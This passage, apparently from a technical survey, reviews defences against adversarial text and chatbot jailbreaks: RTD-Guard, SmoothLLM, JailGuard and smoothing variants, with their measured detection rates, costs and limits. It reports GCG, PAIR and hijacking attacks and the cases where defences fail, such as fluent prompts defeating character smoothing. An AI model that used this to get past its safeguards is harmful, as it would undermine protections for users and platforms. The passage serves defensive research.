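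A squeezer for text tries to turn different versions of a message into the same one. The simplest is spelling correction, which can change a disguised insult back into a word that the classifier has learned. Hosseini and colleagues suggested it, but warned that it might raise more false alarms. A corrector may treat a name, a slang term or a foreign word as a misspelling and replace it with something offensive. It is therefore safer to keep the original text, and send the post to a reviewer when correction sharply raises its score, than to act on the corrected copy alone.

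Synonym replacement swaps rare words for common ones with a similar meaning. It works if the attacker had to use unusual words to mislead the classifier. Paraphrasing rewrites the whole text, so it removes more of the attacker's choices, but it also removes more of the choices an honest writer made.

Hosseini and colleagues also suggested temporarily blocking users after several failed attempts, much as Xu and colleagues proposed for online services.

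### Finding the words that do not fit

Newer detectors look for the altered words before changing anything. In *RTD-Guard*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) use ELECTRA, a language model that learned to spot which words in a sentence another model had replaced. The detector works as follows:

1. ELECTRA gives each word a probability of being a replacement.
2. The detector masks the five most suspicious words.
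3. It runs the classifier on the original and the masked text, and squares the change in the confidence of the original prediction.
4. It flags the text if the result exceeds 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 0.3 in confidence.

In one example, a classifier labeled an altered sports story as science and technology with a confidence of 0.63. After masking, it gave sports 0.98, so science and technology had at most 0.02. The score was therefore at least (0.63 − 0.02)², or 0.37, well above the threshold.

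The table compares this detector with three others on news stories, at a false positive rate of 10%. FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms. WDR deletes each word in turn and feeds the changes in confidence to a trained classifier. GradMask masks the words with the highest gradient-based attributions. The first two attacks substitute synonyms, and BAE uses a language model to choose words that fit the context. TF-adj is a version of TextFooler with stricter rules on grammar and fluency.

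| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adj | Time for 2,444 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | 82.4% | 91.0% | 65.0% | 64.1% | 78 s |
| WDR | 96.5% | 94.2% | 91.4% | 94.1% | 384 s |
| GradMask | 95.4% | 90.9% | 90.6% | 99.0% | 168 s |
| RTD-Guard | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 100% | 35 s |

The classifier alone took 8.9 seconds. FGWS does worst on the two attacks that choose more natural words, as expected of a method that relies on rare words. RTD-Guard had AUCs from 0.965 to 0.989 across the news stories and two sets of reviews.

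The comparison with GradMask also shows a weakness in using attributions to find altered words. In an unaltered review, words like "excellent" matter most to the prediction, so masking several of them changes it and causes a false alarm. ELECTRA instead flags words that don't suit their context, and in unaltered text these are often names or rare terms that matter little to the prediction. How the detector removes the suspicious words makes little difference. The AUC on news stories stayed between 0.965 and 0.980 when Zhu and colleagues deleted them or replaced them with words predicted by a language model.

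It is unclear how well this would work on social media. The news stories had a median length of 44 words, and the reviews over 150. Masking five words of an eight-word comment would remove most of its content, and ELECTRA may treat slang or dialect as out of place. The attacks were also static. At a false positive rate of 10%, the detector would wrongly flag 100,000 of every million honest posts.

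*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) masks important words one after another, measures how much the model's internal representation of the text changes, and passes the sequence of measurements to a small network that classifies the text as adversarial or not.

### When a paraphrase removes the evidence

A squeezer has to remove the attacker's changes while keeping the information the classifier uses. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tests this on detectors of machine-written text by paraphrasing each document before scoring it, since an attacker can control the document but not the paraphrase. The experiment used 100 human-written and 100 machine-written documents, with five paraphrases of each.

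The paraphrasing defence made Fast-DetectGPT worse at distinguishing machine text from human text. It narrowed the gap between their average scores from 4.80 (4.56 for machine text and −0.24 for human text) to 1.18 (−0.50 and −1.68). The AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.81 on ordinary machine text, and from 0.96 to 0.77 on text that someone had already paraphrased to avoid detection.

Fast-DetectGPT depends on writing style, and a paraphraser replaces that style with its own. A rule about meaning should be less affected by paraphrasing, because a reworded threat is still a threat. But a paraphraser that tones down offensive language could also remove the evidence of abuse. An operator should therefore measure the classifier's accuracy on paraphrased posts before relying on the comparison.

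### Running several copies of a prompt

Perturbed-copy defences apply the same idea to chatbots. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) builds on the observation that some jailbreaks depend on a string of odd characters that a program has optimised, and that these strings often stop working when a few characters change. The method makes $N$ copies of the prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then judges whether each answer is harmful, takes a majority vote, and returns one of the answers from the majority.

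Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the model gives a safe answer to one altered copy. If the copies are independent and a tie counts as safe, the probability that the vote comes out safe is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

With ten copies and $\alpha = 0.8$, this is 99.4%. With $\alpha = 0.3$, it is 15%, which is worse than using a single altered copy. Voting makes the model's most frequent result more likely to win, so it helps only if the changes usually break the attack.

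SmoothLLM, which randomly swaps characters in several copies of a prompt, usually defeats optimised strings. GCG, the best-known attack of this type, succeeded 98% of the time on the chatbot Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 without a defence. When SmoothLLM used more than six copies, GCG succeeded less than 1% of the time on either model. SmoothLLM also roughly halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which another language model writes fluent prompts, on Vicuna and GPT-4. Robey and colleagues also ran an adaptive version of GCG against a differentiable stand-in for SmoothLLM. The adaptive attack did no better than the static one, but the stand-in may have been a poor match for the real defence.

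The changes also worsen answers to ordinary prompts. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

JailGuard makes eight altered copies of a prompt and compares the model's answers with one another instead of counting the safe ones. It alters the copies by translating the text, inserting punctuation, or inserting masks mainly into the sentences it ranks as most important. It then turns the answers into vectors and flags the prompt if their divergence exceeds 0.02. One refusal and seven compliant answers can be enough to flag the prompt, whereas SmoothLLM would need at least half of the answers to be safe.

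JailGuard caught 86.1% of 4,000 attack prompts for GPT-3.5 and wrongly flagged 13.8% of 6,000 ordinary ones. The most accurate version of SmoothLLM caught 45% of the attacks and wrongly flagged about 6% of the ordinary prompts. The attacks included hijacking, in which text hidden in the input gives the model a new task. A hijacked model may never refuse, so counting refusals can miss the attack.

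Many of JailGuard's false alarms came from open-ended requests. If a user asks for names for a group chat, the model can easily give eight different lists for eight copies of the request. More copies make this worse, because any pair of very different answers can raise the divergence. Going from 2 copies to 32 raised the detection rate from 66% to 100%, but overall accuracy usually peaked between 6 and 14 copies. Zhang and colleagues estimate that checking a prompt with eight copies takes one to two seconds if the copies run in parallel, and uses 3,600 to 4,000 tokens, which cost about $0.01 at GPT-3.5 prices.

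Their adaptive test misdirected the rule that chooses which sentences to alter most, and lowered the detection rate by at most six percentage points. They did not test an attack that tries to make the eight answers agree, which would test the detector more directly.

### Repairing the copies

Random character changes can leave a prompt hard to read. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) introduced a version that rewrites the prompt while trying to keep its meaning, for example by paraphrasing or summarising it. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, combine the two ideas by first disturbing characters or words and then repairing the text with such a rewrite. These are their results on Vicuna, where the first three columns give the attack success rate:

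| Defence | GCG | PAIR | PAIR aimed at the defence | Ordinary instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | – | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 60% | 19.8% |
| Semantic smoothing, random rewrites | 7.4% | 42% | 48% | 25.2% |
| Disturb and repair, random rewrites | 3.4% | 36% | 40% | 30.5% |
| Semantic smoothing, learned choice | 2.2% | 22% | 28% | 35.4% |
| Disturb and repair, learned choice | 0% | 20% | 22% | 36.7% |

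Readable copies clearly help honest users. However, most of the improvement against PAIR comes from a small network that learns which rewrite suits each prompt. It trains on known jailbreaks, so its advantage may shrink on unfamiliar ones. The undefended model took 0.7 seconds, while the method took 1.6 seconds with two copies and 7.7 seconds with ten.

The guarantee in the title is conditional. With ten copies, the theorem ensures that the vote comes out safe at least 95% of the time only if a single altered copy produces a refusal about 89% of the time. (By the exact formula above, 70% would be enough.) The theorem does not show that any particular attack meets this condition.

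### What later tests found

Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, measured how often SmoothLLM flags honest prompts. They tested three ways of changing characters, with ten copies and 10% of the characters changed. The attack prompts had all succeeded against the undefended model. "Fluent attacks" here means PAIR and AutoDAN, which both avoid strings of odd characters:

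| Model | GCG caught | Fluent attacks caught | General instructions flagged | Question-and-passage tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 97–99.8% | 36–93% | 31–58% | 69–91% |
| Vicuna | 98–99.7% | 11–32% | 8–13% | 33–46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9–11% | 10–24% | about 1% | about 1% |

The defence is unusable on Llama 2 because it would refuse at least three in ten ordinary instructions. This may be partly because the test checks for phrases such as "Sorry", which a model may also use when it can't read a garbled question. GPT-4o-mini answers honest prompts and attacks alike, probably because it can still read most of the altered text. If so, random character changes will become a less useful test as models become more capable.

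SmoothLLM also took about 19 seconds per prompt on Llama 2. Candogan and colleagues' detector took 0.23 seconds because it needs only one pass. It uses a classifier trained on the probabilities of the first few words of the answer. On Llama 2 it caught nearly every attack and flagged at most 0.25% of honest prompts, but on GPT-4o-mini it flagged 11% to 17% of honest prompts. Its training and test data also contained the same kinds of attacks.

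The most recent re-evaluation, *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), tested six open-weight models using only fluent prompts whose harmful intent lies in their meaning. The average attack success rate was 13.3% without a defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 16.0% with semantic smoothing. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but neither defence showed any sign of a benefit. Most of the safety came from the models themselves, since four of the six refused every prompt without any defence.

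The $\alpha$ in the voting formula explains this. Changing a few letters doesn't change what a fluent request means, and a good paraphrase is meant to preserve its meaning. The model therefore answers the copies much as it answers the original, and the vote reproduces its usual behaviour. Pratap and colleagues did not adapt the prompts to the defences, so an attacker who did might do better still.

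### A day in the review queue

Reviewer time limits how many posts a platform can flag. Suppose a platform's classifier passes a million ordinary posts a day and misses 450 altered posts that break a rule, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds per flagged post. Each increase of 0.1 percentage points in the detector's false positive rate adds 1,000 posts a day to the queue, or 8.3 hours of work. A 1% rate means about 83 hours of work a day, and JailGuard's 13.8% would mean 1,150.

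The classifier gives each post a separate probability for nudity, violence and self-harm, so the detector can compute a separate consistency score for each. The simplest policy is to use one threshold for all three, but it can be too loose for one category and too strict for another. The table uses invented but plausible numbers, and assumes that no post appears in two categories:

| Category | Altered posts | One threshold: false alarms | One threshold: caught | Separate thresholds: false alarms | Separate thresholds: caught |
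|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 300 | 8,000 | 270 | 4,500 | 240 |
| Violence | 100 | 1,500 | 70 | 2,000 | 75 |
| Self-harm | 50 | 500 | 20 | 3,000 | 40 |
| Total | 450 | 10,000 | 360 | 9,500 | 355 |
| Reviewer hours | | 86 | | 82 | |

With one threshold, the overall detection rate is 80%, but the system misses 30 of the 50 self-harm posts. Separate thresholds double the number of self-harm posts caught and take slightly less time, but reviewers see 30 fewer altered nudity posts.

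The stricter nudity threshold saves about 29 hours of review and misses 30 more posts, or roughly one per hour saved. The looser self-harm threshold adds 21 hours and catches 20 more posts, also about one per hour. Moving review time from nudity to self-harm is therefore worthwhile if a missed self-harm post does more harm than a missed nudity post. The operator can keep adjusting the thresholds until another hour of review would prevent about the same amount of harm in every category.

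Reviewers can count the false alarms in the queue, but not the altered posts that the detector missed. Checking a random sample of unflagged posts hardly helps, because with separate thresholds only 95 of about 990,000 would be altered, and a sample of 1,000 would include at least one less than 10% of the time. A better method is to take posts that reviewers have already removed, alter them in ways the platform has seen, and run them through the system without publishing them. This gives a detection rate for each category, but only for alterations the operator already knows about.
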